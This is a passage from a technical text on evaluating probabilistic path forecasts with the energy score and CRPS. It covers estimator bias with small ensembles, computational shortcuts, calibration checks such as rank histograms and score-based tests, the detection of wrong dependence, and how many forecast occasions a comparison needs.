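The ensemble transformer trained on nine members reached a slightly lower fair CRPS on the evaluation years than the trajectory transformer, but its spread was about 20% too large. Training it on three members lowered its score much further but made its spread 2.8 times too large. The trajectory transformer gave nearly the same results with three members as with nine, and its spread matched its errors.

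Roberts then applied the networks trained on nine members to forecasts with 100. This comparison used departures from the usual temperature, to separate real skill from the correction of average biases. The ensemble transformer seemed to improve the forecasts in weeks two to six when judged on nine members, but made them worse than the uncorrected ones when judged on 100. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the 100-member set covers only 24 start dates, compared with 288 for the nine-member set, but the theory predicts the reversal. The trajectory transformer is not very successful as a forecast correction, since most of its benefit comes from removing average biases, but it does show that the dependence on ensemble size is avoidable.

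These results are for the CRPS, but the same mechanism applies to the energy score because its spread term has the same form, with distances between paths instead of absolute differences between single values. If an ensemble's members were generated using information about each other, a low fair score is weak evidence of a good forecast unless a separate check shows that the ensemble's spread matches its forecast error.

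This problem is also one reason that Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, evaluate Google's global weather model with the biased plug-in CRPS, although they train it with the fair version, using two sampled forecasts at a time. The model's 64-member ensembles come from two separately trained networks, so the members are not independent draws from a single distribution. If each network supplies half of the members, 32 of a member's 63 partners come from the other network, slightly more than the half that independent draws would give on average. Rasp and colleagues add that the plug-in score better reflects the forecasts users receive, rather than those of a hypothetical infinite ensemble.

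The choice makes little difference with 64 members, where the plug-in bias is about 1.6% for a well-calibrated ensemble. This bias puts WeatherNext 3 at a disadvantage wherever a competitor gets the fair score. That happens in most comparisons with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, because the team had downloaded only 48 members for it and therefore used the fair version.

### How much computing it takes

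Computing the distance between two paths requires one pass over their coordinates. If each path has d numbers, the error term takes about M × d operations. The full spread term uses M(M − 1)/2 different pairs, so its number of operations grows with M² × d. For 1,000 paths of 42 numbers, the error term requires 1,000 distances and the spread term requires 499,500.

In one dimension there is a shortcut. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, sort the members from smallest to largest and then compute the plug-in CRPS in a single pass:

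(2/M²) Σᵢ (x₍ᵢ₎ − y)(M·1{y < x₍ᵢ₎} − i + ½),

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest member. For the earlier forecast of 8, 10 and 12 with an outcome of 11, the sum is 1.5 + 1.5 + 0.5, and multiplying by 2/9 gives 7/9, as before. Sorting takes on the order of M log M steps instead of M². Paths with several coordinates have no single order from smallest to largest, so this method does not carry over directly to the energy score.

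The alternative is to use fewer pairs. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, describe two ways to do so. The split-half estimator pairs each member in the first half of the ensemble with one in the second half and averages the M/2 distances:

(2/M) Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − xⱼ₊M/2‖, for j from 1 to M/2.

The K-band estimator compares each member with the next K members in the list, returning to the start after the last one:

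1/(MK) Σⱼ Σₖ ‖xⱼ − xⱼ₊ₖ‖, for j from 1 to M and k from 1 to K.

Half of either average replaces the spread term. Setting K = M − 1 gives the fair estimator. Setting K = M also compares each member with itself and gives the plug-in estimator. For any smaller K, the estimate is unbiased if the members are independent, and computing it takes about M × K × d operations.

Using fewer pairs makes the estimate noisier, but by less than if the M² distances were independent, because they come from only M independent paths. For a large ensemble of independent normal values in one dimension, the variance of the split-half estimate is about 2.2 times that of the full one. The ratio is 1.6 with K = 1 and 1.12 with K = 5. For long paths of independent normal values, the three ratios are about 2, 1.5 and 1.1. A few neighbours per member therefore give nearly the full precision, which supports Ziel and Berk's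 advice to choose a small K when M is large. If drawing new paths takes little compute, doubling M and using the split-half version can be even better.

Both shortcuts depend on the order of the members. If a file orders the members by model version or by their totals, neighbouring paths will be too similar and the K-band estimate will be too small. Shuffling the members first removes the problem.

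Memory can become a limit before computing time does. According to Earth2Studio's documentation, a global weather map has about a million grid points, so 50 members take up some 200 megabytes for a single variable at a single time. A program that stored the differences between all 2,500 ordered pairs at once would need about 10 gigabytes. Neither memory nor computing time is a problem for forecasts of 28 days of demand for a few products.

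### Which units to measure the distance in

The Euclidean distance adds up squared differences, so coordinates with large variances dominate it. Suppose a path contains the daily sales of two products, one with a standard deviation of 100 units and the other with 5. The first contributes 400 times as much to the average squared distance as the second. The energy score is still strictly proper, but from any realistic number of forecasts we will learn almost nothing about how well the second product is forecast.

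The usual remedy is to standardise by dividing each variable by a measure of its typical variation, such as its historical standard deviation. Every forecast and the outcome must be divided by the same numbers. If these numbers are positive and fixed in advance, different paths remain different after standardising, so the score remains strictly proper.

The divisor should come from data available before the forecast period. It may vary between forecast dates, for example if it is the standard deviation over the preceding year. It must not depend on the outcome, because that can make a proper score improper. Suppose demand will be 10 or 30 with equal probability, and someone divides the CRPS by the observed demand to get a relative error. Outcomes of 10 then count three times as much as outcomes of 30, so the forecast with the best expected score gives 10 a probability of ¾ instead of the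 true ½. Standardising by the variation within the test period can cause a subtler form of the same problem. Dividing by the forecast's spread is also a mistake, because a forecaster could then lower the score by issuing a wider ensemble.

Time steps raise the same issue as variables. Uncertainty usually grows with the horizon, so the last steps of a path tend to have the largest variances. In a random walk, where each day adds an independent change of the same typical size, the variance on day t is proportional to t. Over 28 days, the last week accounts for 43% of the average squared distance between two paths and the first week for 7%. Doubling the squared differences in the last week therefore increases the distance by about 20%, compared with about 3% for the first week.

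Dividing each step by the typical size of past changes over the same horizon would give every day a similar influence. That would suit a shop that reorders every few days, because it cares about the first week, which has little effect on the raw distance. The original units may be better for a shop that has to buy stock for the whole month, because an error of 50 units costs it about the same on day 3 as on day 27.

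Standardising the variables doesn't remove the need for judgement either. Rasp and colleagues normalise the variables that WeatherNext 3 predicts but still weight them by hand in the training loss, giving 0.5 to air temperature near the ground and 0.025 to each component of the wind ten metres up.

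## Does a low energy score mean that a forecast is calibrated and sharp?

A low energy score does not guarantee that a forecast is calibrated or sharp. The average score depends on how unpredictable the outcomes are, how much information the forecast contains, and how far its probabilities are from the frequencies with which outcomes occur. An informative forecast with systematically wrong probabilities can therefore score better than a calibrated but less informative one.

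### Uncertainty, resolution and miscalibration

When outcomes follow a distribution Q, the expected energy score of a forecast P is the outcome's irreducible uncertainty plus half the energy distance between P and Q. In practice Q changes from one occasion to the next, and we see only one outcome from each Q.

We can instead compare a forecast with the outcomes that follow it. Let Q(P) be the distribution of outcomes on the occasions when the forecaster issues P, and let Q̄ be the distribution of outcomes over all occasions. A forecaster is auto-calibrated if Q(P) = P for every forecast P that they issue. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derived the following decomposition for outcomes with finitely many possible values, and Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, extended it to forecasts of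 all types:

expected score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration.

For the energy score with β = 1, the terms are

- uncertainty: ½ E‖Y − Y′‖, where Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q̄
- resolution: half the energy distance between Q(P) and Q̄, averaged over occasions
- miscalibration: half the energy distance between P and Q(P), averaged over occasions.

The derivation uses the two-part split twice. First, when the forecast is P, the expected score is the uncertainty that remains within Q(P) plus half the energy distance from P to Q(P). Averaging over all forecasts gives the remaining uncertainty plus the miscalibration. Second, a forecaster who always issues Q̄ has an expected score equal to the total uncertainty. Applying the split to each group of occasions that share a forecast P, then averaging over the groups, shows that this score also equals the remaining uncertainty plus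 the resolution. The remaining uncertainty is therefore the total uncertainty minus the resolution.

Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate occasions with different outcomes. A forecaster who always issues a narrow distribution around the same path is sharp but has no resolution.

### A sharp, miscalibrated forecast that wins

Pohle illustrates the terms with several imaginary forecasters of a single value. The same forecasters can predict a two-day path. Suppose each day's demand, measured as a departure from its usual level, is a signal plus noise. All signals and noises are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The "noisy" forecaster observes each signal with an error of variance ½ but treats the observation as exact. In the table, N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. The uncertainty is 1.253 for every forecaster.

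| Forecaster | Forecast for each day | Spread term | Resolution | Miscalibration | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | N(0, 2) | 1.253 | 0 | 0 | 1.253 |
| Informed | N(signal, 1) | 0.886 | 0.367 | 0 | 0.886 |
| Noisy | N(noisy signal, 1) | 0.886 | 0.230 | 0.072 | 1.095 |
| Noisy, recalibrated | N(⅔ × noisy signal, 4/3) | 1.023 | 0.230 | 0 | 1.023 |
| Sign-reversed | N(−signal, 1) | 0.886 | 0.367 | 1.298 | 2.184 |

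The noisy forecaster is overconfident, with a forecast variance of 1 when the errors have a variance of 1.5. The unconditional forecaster is perfectly calibrated but vague, and its score is worse, at 1.253 compared with 1.095. Proper use of the noisy signal would lower the unconditional forecaster's score by 0.230, while miscalibration raises the noisy forecaster's score by only 0.072. The two scores alone don't show that the noisy forecaster could get down to 1.023 by correcting a systematic mistake.

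The spread term, half the mean distance between two draws, is the same for the informed, noisy and sign-reversed forecasters, although their scores range from 0.886 to 2.184. It does not use the outcomes, so it cannot measure calibration. Calibration affects the score through the relation between the error term and the spread term. If a forecast is auto-calibrated, the outcome is on average as far from a draw as two draws are from each other. The error term is then twice the spread term, so the expected score equals the spread term, as in the three calibrated rows. Among calibrated forecasters, a lower expected score therefore means a sharper forecast, with sharpness measured by the spread term. Pic and colleagues call a forecast's expected score under its own distribution its entropy, and propose it as a measure of sharpness.

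The ranking also depends on the amount of noise and on the scoring rule. Under the energy score, the noisy forecaster scores better than the unconditional one until the variance of the signal's error reaches about 0.91. Under the log score the limit is 0.69, so at a variance of 0.8 the two scores rank the forecasters in opposite order. Bröcker concludes that, in general, we cannot know in advance how a score will rank unreliable forecasts, because more resolution can offset poorer reliability.

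Reporting the three terms for real forecasts would be useful, but they are difficult to estimate because they depend on Q(P), and a forecasting system rarely issues exactly the same distribution twice. In *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) discuss a method that pools the outcomes after identical forecasts. If every forecast is different, each pool contains one outcome, the "recalibrated" forecast is that outcome with certainty, and the whole score counts as miscalibration. For the CRPS, they avoid this by assuming that higher forecasts should go with higher outcomes and fitting the recalibrated distributions under that constraint. This works for single numbers but not for paths, which have no such order. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) uses a version for squared error, where recalibration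 only has to estimate a mean. For whole paths, checking calibration separately is usually more practical.

### Rank histograms for whole paths

For a single value, the standard check ranks the outcome among the M members. If the outcome and the members behave like draws from the same distribution, all M + 1 positions are equally likely, and a histogram of the ranks over many occasions is flat. If the ensembles are too narrow, the outcome often falls outside them and the histogram is U-shaped. If they are too wide, the histogram has a hump in the middle. A slope indicates bias, with too many high ranks meaning that the forecasts are too low.

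To rank paths, we first need to turn each path into one number, its pre-rank. We pool the outcome with the members, compute every path's pre-rank and record the position of the outcome's. Ties are broken at random. Three common choices are

- multivariate rank: the number of paths in the pool, including the path itself, that are at or below it at every step
- average rank: the path's rank at each step, averaged over the steps
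- band depth: the number of paths above it times the number below it at each step, averaged over the steps.

*Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities* introduced the multivariate rank along with its application of the energy score to wind. Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz (2013), in *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms*, proposed the other two. Suppose the ensemble has two members, with demands of (9, 11) and (11, 9). The outcome's position among the three paths depends on the pre-rank:

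| Outcome | Multivariate rank | Average rank | Band depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 12) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| (8, 8) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (10, 10) | random | random | 3 |

The multivariate rank fails on long paths. With 15 independent steps, the chance that one path lies below another at every step is 1 in 32,768, so nearly all paths tie, and breaking the ties at random makes the rank histogram flat. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated 19-member ensembles with half or twice the correct standard deviation. At 15 steps, the multivariate rank histograms looked almost uniform despite these errors, and they report that larger ensembles do not solve the problem.

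The average rank avoids most ties, and its histogram can be read much like the one for a single value. It is also sensitive to dependence between days. If the members vary independently from day to day, their high and low ranks cancel, so their average ranks stay near the middle. An outcome that stays high or low for the whole period then gets an extreme rank. A U-shaped histogram can therefore mean that the ensemble is too narrow or that its correlations are too weak. A separate histogram for each day helps to distinguish the two.

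The average-rank histogram can miss errors that offset each other, such as biases in opposite directions on different days or opposing errors in the correlations. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated 15-step outcomes whose correlations oscillated around those of the forecast as the time lag grew. The average-rank histogram was flat, but the band-depth histogram indicated a problem.

Band depth measures how central a path is, so its histogram must be read differently. Too many low ranks mean that the outcome is often on the outside, because the ensemble is too narrow or biased. The method cannot show the direction of a bias. In the example, (12, 12) and (8, 8) both get rank 1. Too many high ranks mean that the ensemble is too wide. A U shape suggests correlations that are too weak, and a hump suggests correlations that are too strong.

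Thorarinsdottir and colleagues also tested the methods on ECMWF temperature forecasts for Berlin's Tegel airport, with 12 steps from 6 to 72 hours ahead and 823 days of outcomes. They first corrected each step separately, so that the single-step histograms were nearly flat, and then joined the steps in three ways. Treating the steps as independent gave a U-shaped average-rank histogram and a band-depth histogram with too many low ranks. Copying the order of the members in the original ensemble helped considerably. Drawing all 12 errors jointly from a normal distribution with estimated covariances gave nearly uniform histograms. The single-step forecasts were similar in all three cases, so the differences between the histograms come mainly from the dependence between steps.

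Another approach is to choose pre-ranks that each describe one feature of a path. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, use the mean of a path's values, their variance within the path, and a measure of how similar neighbouring values are relative to that variance. In simulations with ten coordinates, these mostly identified errors in the mean, the variance and the correlation respectively. The separation is imperfect because strongly dependent values stay close together, which also makes their variance within the path small. *Enforcing Calibration in Multi-Output Probabilistic Regression with Pre-rank Regularization* (2025) also describes each pre-rank as highlighting one aspect of a forecast, so a flat histogram for one pre-rank does not show that the forecast is calibrated in the other aspects.

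A flat histogram also doesn't show that a forecast is informative. The unconditional forecaster in the earlier example would get a flat histogram with any of these pre-ranks. And because a histogram pools many occasions, errors in different seasons can cancel. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the ranks over time with e-values, a running measure of evidence against calibration. They use the earlier ranks to estimate how likely each rank is on the next occasion, then multiply a running product by M + 1 times the estimate for the rank that occurs. If the product reaches 20, they can reject calibration at the 5% level without fixing the test's length in advance.

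### Testing calibration with a score

Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2022), in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, use a scoring rule to reduce each path to one number. They then compare the score the forecast received with the scores it would receive if outcomes came from the forecast distribution. With the energy score, the comparison requires only sampled paths.

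Their entropy test looks at the average of

D = E‖X − y‖ − E‖X − X′‖,

the realised energy score minus the score expected under the forecast itself. Auto-calibration implies an average of zero, which a t-test can check. A positive average indicates overconfidence. For the noisy forecaster it is 1.095 − 0.886 = 0.209.

The second test, the generalised Box transform test, uses the whole distribution of scores. For each occasion, it computes the fraction of new draws from the forecast that score no worse than the actual outcome. The spread term is the same for the draws and the outcome, so the test only needs to compare their mean distances to the forecast's paths. If the forecasts are auto-calibrated, the fractions are uniform between 0 and 1. Too many large fractions indicate overconfidence.

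Knüppel and colleagues compared the tests on simulated data. The forecast was a normal distribution in which every variable had variance 1 and every pair had correlation 0.5. With ten variables and 200 occasions, the tests rejected it at the 5% level in the following shares of simulations:

| How the outcomes differed from the forecast | Average-rank test | Entropy test | Box transform test |
|---|---|---|---|
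| Variance 1.21 instead of 1 | 11% | 97% | 93% |
| Correlation 0.4 instead of 0.5 | 47% | 8% | 58% |
| Heavier tails, same variances and correlations | 14% | 14% | 100% |

The entropy test barely detects the wrong correlation because it depends on average distances, on which correlations have little effect. Correlations have no effect on average squared distances.

The entropy test also misses errors that cancel over time. Knüppel and colleagues applied both tests to forecasts of US growth, inflation and interest rates from 1965 to 2021. One model assumed constant volatility, which made it overconfident before the mid-1980s and underconfident in the calmer decades after. With the energy score, the Box transform test rejected this model at every horizon, with p-values of at most 1.2%, while the entropy test never rejected it at the 5% level.

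The Box transform test is more powerful but harder to interpret. Allen and colleagues used the energy score as a pre-rank for 20-member ensembles and got nearly the same rank histogram, with too many high ranks, for almost every kind of error. They attribute this to each member being part of the ensemble used to score it, while the outcome is not. Knüppel and colleagues avoid this by drawing two separate samples from the forecast, one to represent it and one to supply the comparison draws.

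Even with unlimited data, both tests can miss a large error in dependence. Suppose the forecast for two days consists of independent normal values with mean 0 and variance 1. The real outcomes have the same distribution of distances from (0, 0), but both days always have the same value, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. Each day's variance is still 1, but the correlation is 1 instead of 0. The forecast distribution is the same in every direction from (0, 0), so an outcome's energy score depends only on its distance from that point. The energy scores therefore have the distribution that the forecast implies, and neither test can detect the error. An average-rank histogram would reveal it by being U-shaped.

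## Can the energy score detect wrong dependence?

The energy score is strictly proper, so a forecast with the right marginals and the wrong dependence always has a higher expected score than the true distribution. The increase is usually small, so many researchers concluded that the score detects wrong dependence poorly. Later work showed that even a small increase can be easy to detect if both forecasts cover the same occasions and have large ensembles.

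### What it costs to ignore a correlation

The doubts go back to a technical report. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, simulated 1,000 occasions on which two values follow a joint normal distribution. One forecaster knows this distribution. The other gets the mean, the variance or the correlation wrong. To compute the scores, Pinson and Tastu drew 1,000 samples from each forecast, and they compared the results with a relative measure:

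relative change = (expected score of the wrong forecast − expected score of the true distribution) / expected score of the true distribution.

The numerator is half the energy distance between the two distributions, and the denominator is the irreducible uncertainty. If both values have variance 1 and the second forecaster assumes they are uncorrelated, the exact figures are as follows.

| True correlation | Score of the true distribution | Score when ignoring the correlation | Relative change |
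|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.871 | 0.879 | 0.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.843 | 0.868 | 2.9% |
| 1 | 0.798 | 0.857 | 7.4% |

In the last row, which Pinson and Tastu emphasise, the two values are always equal but the forecaster treats them as independent, and the score is only 7.4% worse. They call 7.4% an upper bound, but it applies only to forecasters who ignore dependence. A forecaster who reports a correlation of −1 when the true correlation is 1 scores 22% worse.

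The penalty is also larger for overstating a correlation than for understating it by the same amount. If the true correlation is 0.5, the penalty is 1.4% for a forecast of 0.9 and 0.6% for a forecast of 0.1. Pinson and Tastu point out that this weakens the incentive to model dependence at all, because a forecaster who is unsure of a correlation risks less by forecasting one close to zero.

They also found that errors in the mean changed the score far more than errors in the variance, which changed it more than errors in the correlation. But the errors they compared differed greatly in size, and the mean was off by as much as 15 standard deviations. With perfectly correlated values, ignoring the correlation worsens the score about as much as missing both means by 0.4 standard deviations. Halving the standard deviation worsens it by 8.1%, only slightly more than ignoring the correlation. The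 percentages are therefore low partly because the energy score changes only slightly in response to many errors that a forecaster would consider serious.

### Why the penalty stays below 15% on longer paths

The relative change grows with the number of steps n but levels off at about 14.8%, even though a longer path has more pairs of days to get wrong. The limit is easy to derive when every value has mean 0 and variance 1 and all values on a path are equal.

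Two draws from the true distribution are then constant paths at levels x and x′. The distance between them is √n |x − x′|, which has mean 1.128√n. The expected score of the true distribution is half that mean, or 0.564√n.

The wrong forecast has the same marginals but independent steps. The squared distance between two of its paths is a sum of n independent terms with mean 2, so on a long path the distance is always close to √(2n), and the spread term is about 0.707√n. If the outcome is a constant path at level y, its squared distance from a forecast path is close to n(1 + y²). Averaging the square root of this over y gives an error term of 1.354√n. The score is therefore about

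(1.354 − 0.707)√n = 0.647√n,

which is 14.8% more than 0.564√n. Pinson and Tastu give an exact formula for every n. At 28 steps the increase is already 14.3%.

The penalty is so small because the spread term, which the score subtracts, offsets most of it. Ignoring the dependence raises the error term from 1.128√n to 1.354√n, an increase of 0.226√n, but it also raises the spread term by 0.143√n. For a shop whose demand is the same on all 28 days, a forecast that ignores the dependence is disastrous because it implies a standard deviation of 5.3 units for the 28-day total, when the true value is 28.

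### Small differences can be easy to detect

Pinson and Tastu define discrimination as giving significantly different scores to forecasts of different quality. But the relative change they use doesn't account for noise, so it can't show which differences are significant. Ziel and Berk made this objection in 2019 and repeated the experiment with the Diebold-Mariano test, a 1995 significance test for comparing forecasts.

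The test uses the difference between two forecasts' scores on each occasion. If d̄ is the mean difference over N occasions and s is the standard deviation of the differences, the test statistic is

DM = d̄ / (s/√N).

If the two forecasts are equally good on average and N is large, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution. So we reject equal accuracy at the 5% level if DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

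In the example of two perfectly correlated values, with exact scores, the forecast that ignores the correlation scores worse by 0.059 on average. The score of the true distribution has a standard deviation of 0.57 across occasions, because extreme outcomes give high scores whatever the forecast. Both forecasts are scored against the same outcome, so most of this variation cancels in the difference between their scores, which has a standard deviation of only 0.017. Ten occasions are therefore enough for a DM statistic of about 11. The forecast that ignores the correlation scores worse whenever the outcome is within four standard deviations of the mean.

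The test assumes that the average difference is stable over time. The simple formula also assumes that the differences are uncorrelated from one occasion to the next. A shop that issues a 28-day forecast every morning violates this second assumption, because consecutive forecasts share 27 days. The usual remedy is to use a standard error that allows for the correlation, or to use forecasts that do not overlap.

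Ziel and Berk used 16,384 sampled paths per forecast and 512 occasions. The relative changes in the energy score were as small as those in the original study, but the test results were much more favourable. When the true correlation was 0, the energy score gave a DM statistic of about 4 or more for forecast correlations of 0.4 and above or −0.5 and below, even though a forecast correlation of 0.4 raises the expected score by only 0.5%.

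For comparison, they used the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which depends only on the forecast's mean and covariance matrix. It is a demanding benchmark because it is equivalent to the log score for normal distributions. It reached a statistic of 4 at correlations of 0.4 and −0.4, so the energy score was nearly as sensitive. The variogram score, which compares differences between pairs of coordinates, reached 4 only at correlations of 0.6 and −0.5, although it did better when the true correlation was strongly positive.

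Relative changes in the scores give a very different impression from the DM statistic. When the true correlation is −0.8 and the forecast correlation is 0.3, Ziel and Berk report a change of about 5% for the energy score and 175% for the Dawid-Sebastiani score. Much of this contrast depends on the units. Expressing the same values in a unit ten times smaller adds the same constant to the Dawid-Sebastiani score of both forecasts, which reduces its relative change to about 16% but leaves the DM statistic unchanged.

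In a second study, Ziel and Berk compared the types of error more fairly. Starting from a correlation of 0.71, they chose errors in the mean, variance and correlation that all worsen the expected log score by the same amount. With 8,192 paths and 256 occasions, the average DM statistic for every error was between about 3 and 8 with the energy score, compared with about 5 to 9 with the Dawid-Sebastiani score. The energy score was noticeably less powerful here, but it did detect the wrong correlations.

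The two measures can even lead to different choices of the exponent β. *Investigations on the discrimination ability of multivariate scoring rules* (Stock, 2022) varies β for the forecast that ignores a perfect correlation between two values. The relative change is largest near β = 0.72, at 8.0%, while the DM statistic keeps rising as β falls towards zero. A β below 0.72 is therefore a better choice for detecting this error.

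### Dependence beyond correlation

Normal distributions are a convenient test case, but their dependence consists entirely of correlations. Ziel and Berk also tried an example based on household electricity use. Someone showers every morning at 6, 7 or 8 o'clock, with equal probability. Without the shower, electricity use in each of the three hours is normal with variance 1. The shower adds 5 units to one of them.

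One of the wrong forecasts has the correct marginals but treats the hours as independent, so about 30% of its mornings have no shower and 4% have three. Another is a joint normal distribution with the correct means and covariances, whose sample paths have no distinct peak. The CRPS cannot detect the first error, and the Dawid-Sebastiani score cannot detect the second. With only 32 occasions, the energy score's average DM statistic was at least about 4 for each of seven wrong forecasts. This is a strong argument for a strictly proper score, since we rarely know in advance what kind of error to look for.

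### The problem of small ensembles

These results rely on thousands of sampled paths per forecast, and many real systems produce far fewer. In a wind-power application with 645 values per path, Pinson and Tastu used only 10 paths for each of 8,760 hours. Computing the average energy score still took more than 12 hours on eight processor cores.

A small ensemble adds noise to the score, and comparing forecasts on the same occasions does not remove this noise if each forecast has its own random draws. In the shower example, Ziel and Berk found that 16 paths were far too few to detect most of the errors. For the two forecasts described above, the DM statistic may not have reached its maximum even at 16,384 paths.

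Stock used ensembles of 20 and 100 members for normally distributed paths with 5 or 15 steps. The correlation between neighbouring steps was 0.72 in the true distribution and 0.61 or 0.80 in the wrong forecasts. Even with 5,000 occasions, the energy score with β = 1 mostly failed to separate the wrong forecasts from the right one. With β = 0.1 it usually succeeded, and so did the variogram score. Based on two-value experiments with 16,384 draws per forecast, Stock rejects the claim that the energy score is poor at judging dependence. The later experiments support a narrower claim, that the energy score with the usual β is poor at detecting moderate errors in correlation.

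*Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (Alexander, Coulon and colleagues, 2021) gives further evidence in favour of the variogram score. Its simulations used a varied set of models and were based on historical commodity prices, exchange rates and interest rates. A variogram score of order 0.5 did better overall than the energy score. This setting is more realistic than two normal values, but the paper's measures are relative scores and an error rate, the share of occasions on which a wrong model scores better than the true one. The error rate ignores the size of each difference, so a score could have a high error rate and still identify the true model reliably once we average over many occasions.

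### What a significance test leaves open

The DM statistic grows with the square root of the number of occasions, so with enough occasions even a trivial difference becomes significant. A large value shows that the difference in average score is real, but not that the better-scoring forecast has the better dependence. The size of the penalty for wrong dependence matters here too.

The shop's demand is the same on all 28 days, with mean 10 and variance 1. The first forecaster has the correct marginals but treats the days as independent. The second knows that demand is the same every day but sets the mean 0.6 units too high.

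| Forecast | Increase in expected energy score | Increase in expected CRPS of the 28-day total |
|---|---|---|
| Correct marginals, independent days | 14.3% | 25.0% |
| Correct dependence, mean too high | 17.7% | 17.7% |

The first forecast has the better energy score, although the second predicts the total better. More data would only make us more confident in this ranking. Pinson and Tastu's measure shows how large an error in the marginals must be to outweigh an error in dependence. When two forecasts differ in both respects, we cannot tell from their energy scores alone which one models dependence better.

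### Holding the marginals fixed

One way around this problem is to compare forecasts with identical marginals. Any difference in their energy scores then comes from differences in dependence or from errors in computing the scores.

Ziel and Berk tried a version of this on monthly airline passenger numbers from 1949 to 1960. They took a simple time-series model and made its random shocks in neighbouring months move together. The average CRPS stayed at about 28.3, but the energy score rose from 120.8 to 197.3. Dependence alone is unlikely to explain this 63% increase, because even completely reversing the correlation raises the score by only 22% for normal distributions. The K-band estimator, which they used with K = 1, may be one cause, since it makes the score too high if neighbouring paths in the list are similar. The 19 forecast periods also overlapped, which makes the very small p-values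 unreliable.

Choi and colleagues provide better evidence. They took marginal forecasts from three foundation models (Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2) on 14 tasks with several variables, including weather, electricity and economic data. All methods reshuffled the same values, so the marginals were identical. The baseline combined the values independently. "Temporal" coupling linked the time steps of each variable, using a correlation estimated from that variable's history. "Channel" coupling linked different variables at the same time step, using their past correlations.

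They scored the paths with the fair energy score and two variogram scores, one for pairs of times within a variable and one for pairs of variables at the same time. With 100 paths, the improvements over independent combination were:

| Coupling | Energy score | Variogram score across times | Variogram score across variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 2.65% | 21.6% | 0.0% |
| Channel | 0.02% | −0.02% | 4.7% |
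| Both | 2.52% | 21.6% | 4.7% |

The zeros in the variogram columns are a check on the design, since linking time steps cannot change the relation between variables at one time, and linking variables cannot change the relation between time steps of one variable. A modest gain in energy score can accompany a large practical gain. Linking time steps improved the energy score only modestly, but it improved the CRPS for the highest value anywhere in the forecast by 25%.

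Channel coupling improved the energy score only slightly, but the improvement does not seem to be pure noise. In the version with 10 paths it was also 0.02%, and Choi and colleagues give a 95% interval of −0.007 to −0.001 for the average change, on a score of about 8.9. They also ran a control that used both couplings but randomly reassigned the past correlations to the wrong variables. The correct assignment had the better energy score on 11 of the 14 tasks, and the interval for the average difference again excluded zero. The energy score therefore responded to the relations between variables, but the effect would not be visible in a table rounded to one decimal place.

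Percentage improvements in different scores are not directly comparable, because each score has its own baseline and irreducible uncertainty. A score that improves by 4.7% is not necessarily 235 times as good at detecting errors as one that improves by 0.02%. To compare how well they detect errors, we would need to know the noise in each score difference as well as its size.

A fixed-marginal experiment also shows only which of the tested couplings is better, not what the true dependence is. When a coupling brings little improvement, either the score is insensitive or the coupling is poor. Past correlations were not always a good guide. With both couplings, the variogram score across variables improved on 11 of the 14 tasks but got worse on the other three, including by 9% for weekly new COVID cases in the UK.

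*Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) describes another control for models that predict a new correlation matrix for each forecast. Besides replacing the predicted matrix with the identity matrix (independence) or a fixed historical average, it swaps predicted matrices between dates and between stations, leaving each forecast's means and variances unchanged. If the swap doesn't worsen the scores, there is no evidence that the model has learned how dependence changes from one forecast to the next, even if it scores clearly better than it would assuming independence.

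## How much data does it take to tell two path forecasts apart?

The amount of data needed depends on three numbers. The path dimension d is the number of values in one path, for example 84 for the daily demand for three products over 28 days. The ensemble size m is the number of sampled paths that represent each forecast. The number of forecast occasions n is the number of times we can compare a forecast with what happened. A single forecast for 1,000 products over 28 days gives us 28,000 observed values, but they form only one path, so n is 1.

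### How many occasions a given error requires

The Diebold-Mariano test shows whether a difference in average score is significant. Planning a comparison also requires the test's statistical power, the probability that it detects a real difference. Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, calculate the power from the score difference on a single occasion. They score a wrong forecast and the true distribution against the same outcome, using m sampled paths from each, and subtract the true distribution's score from the wrong forecast's. This difference has mean μ and standard deviation σ.

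The average over n independent occasions has mean μ and standard deviation σ/√n, and it is roughly normal if n is large enough. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the wrong forecast if the average is above 1.645 σ/√n. Therefore

power = Φ(√n μ/σ − 1.645),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a power of 0.8, the expression in brackets must be 0.842, which gives

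n = (1.645 + 0.842)² (σ/μ)² ≈ 6.2 (σ/μ)².

If we don't know in advance which forecast is better, we need a two-sided test, which takes about 27% more occasions.

Consider again the forecast that treats two perfectly correlated values as independent. With exact scores, μ is 0.059 and σ is 0.017, so the formula gives less than one occasion. With m independent paths per forecast and the fair estimator, μ stays the same, but both ensembles add sampling noise. The variance of the difference is then about

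σ² = 0.0003 + 1.21/m + 0.63/(m(m − 1)).

| Paths per forecast | σ | Occasions for a power of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.358 | 230 |
| 32 | 0.197 | 69 |
| 100 | 0.111 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 3 |

The normal approximation is poor for three occasions, so the last row shows only that very few occasions are needed. The table helps explain why Ziel and Berk, using thousands of paths, found the energy score sensitive to wrong correlations, while Stock, using 20 or 100, mostly did not.

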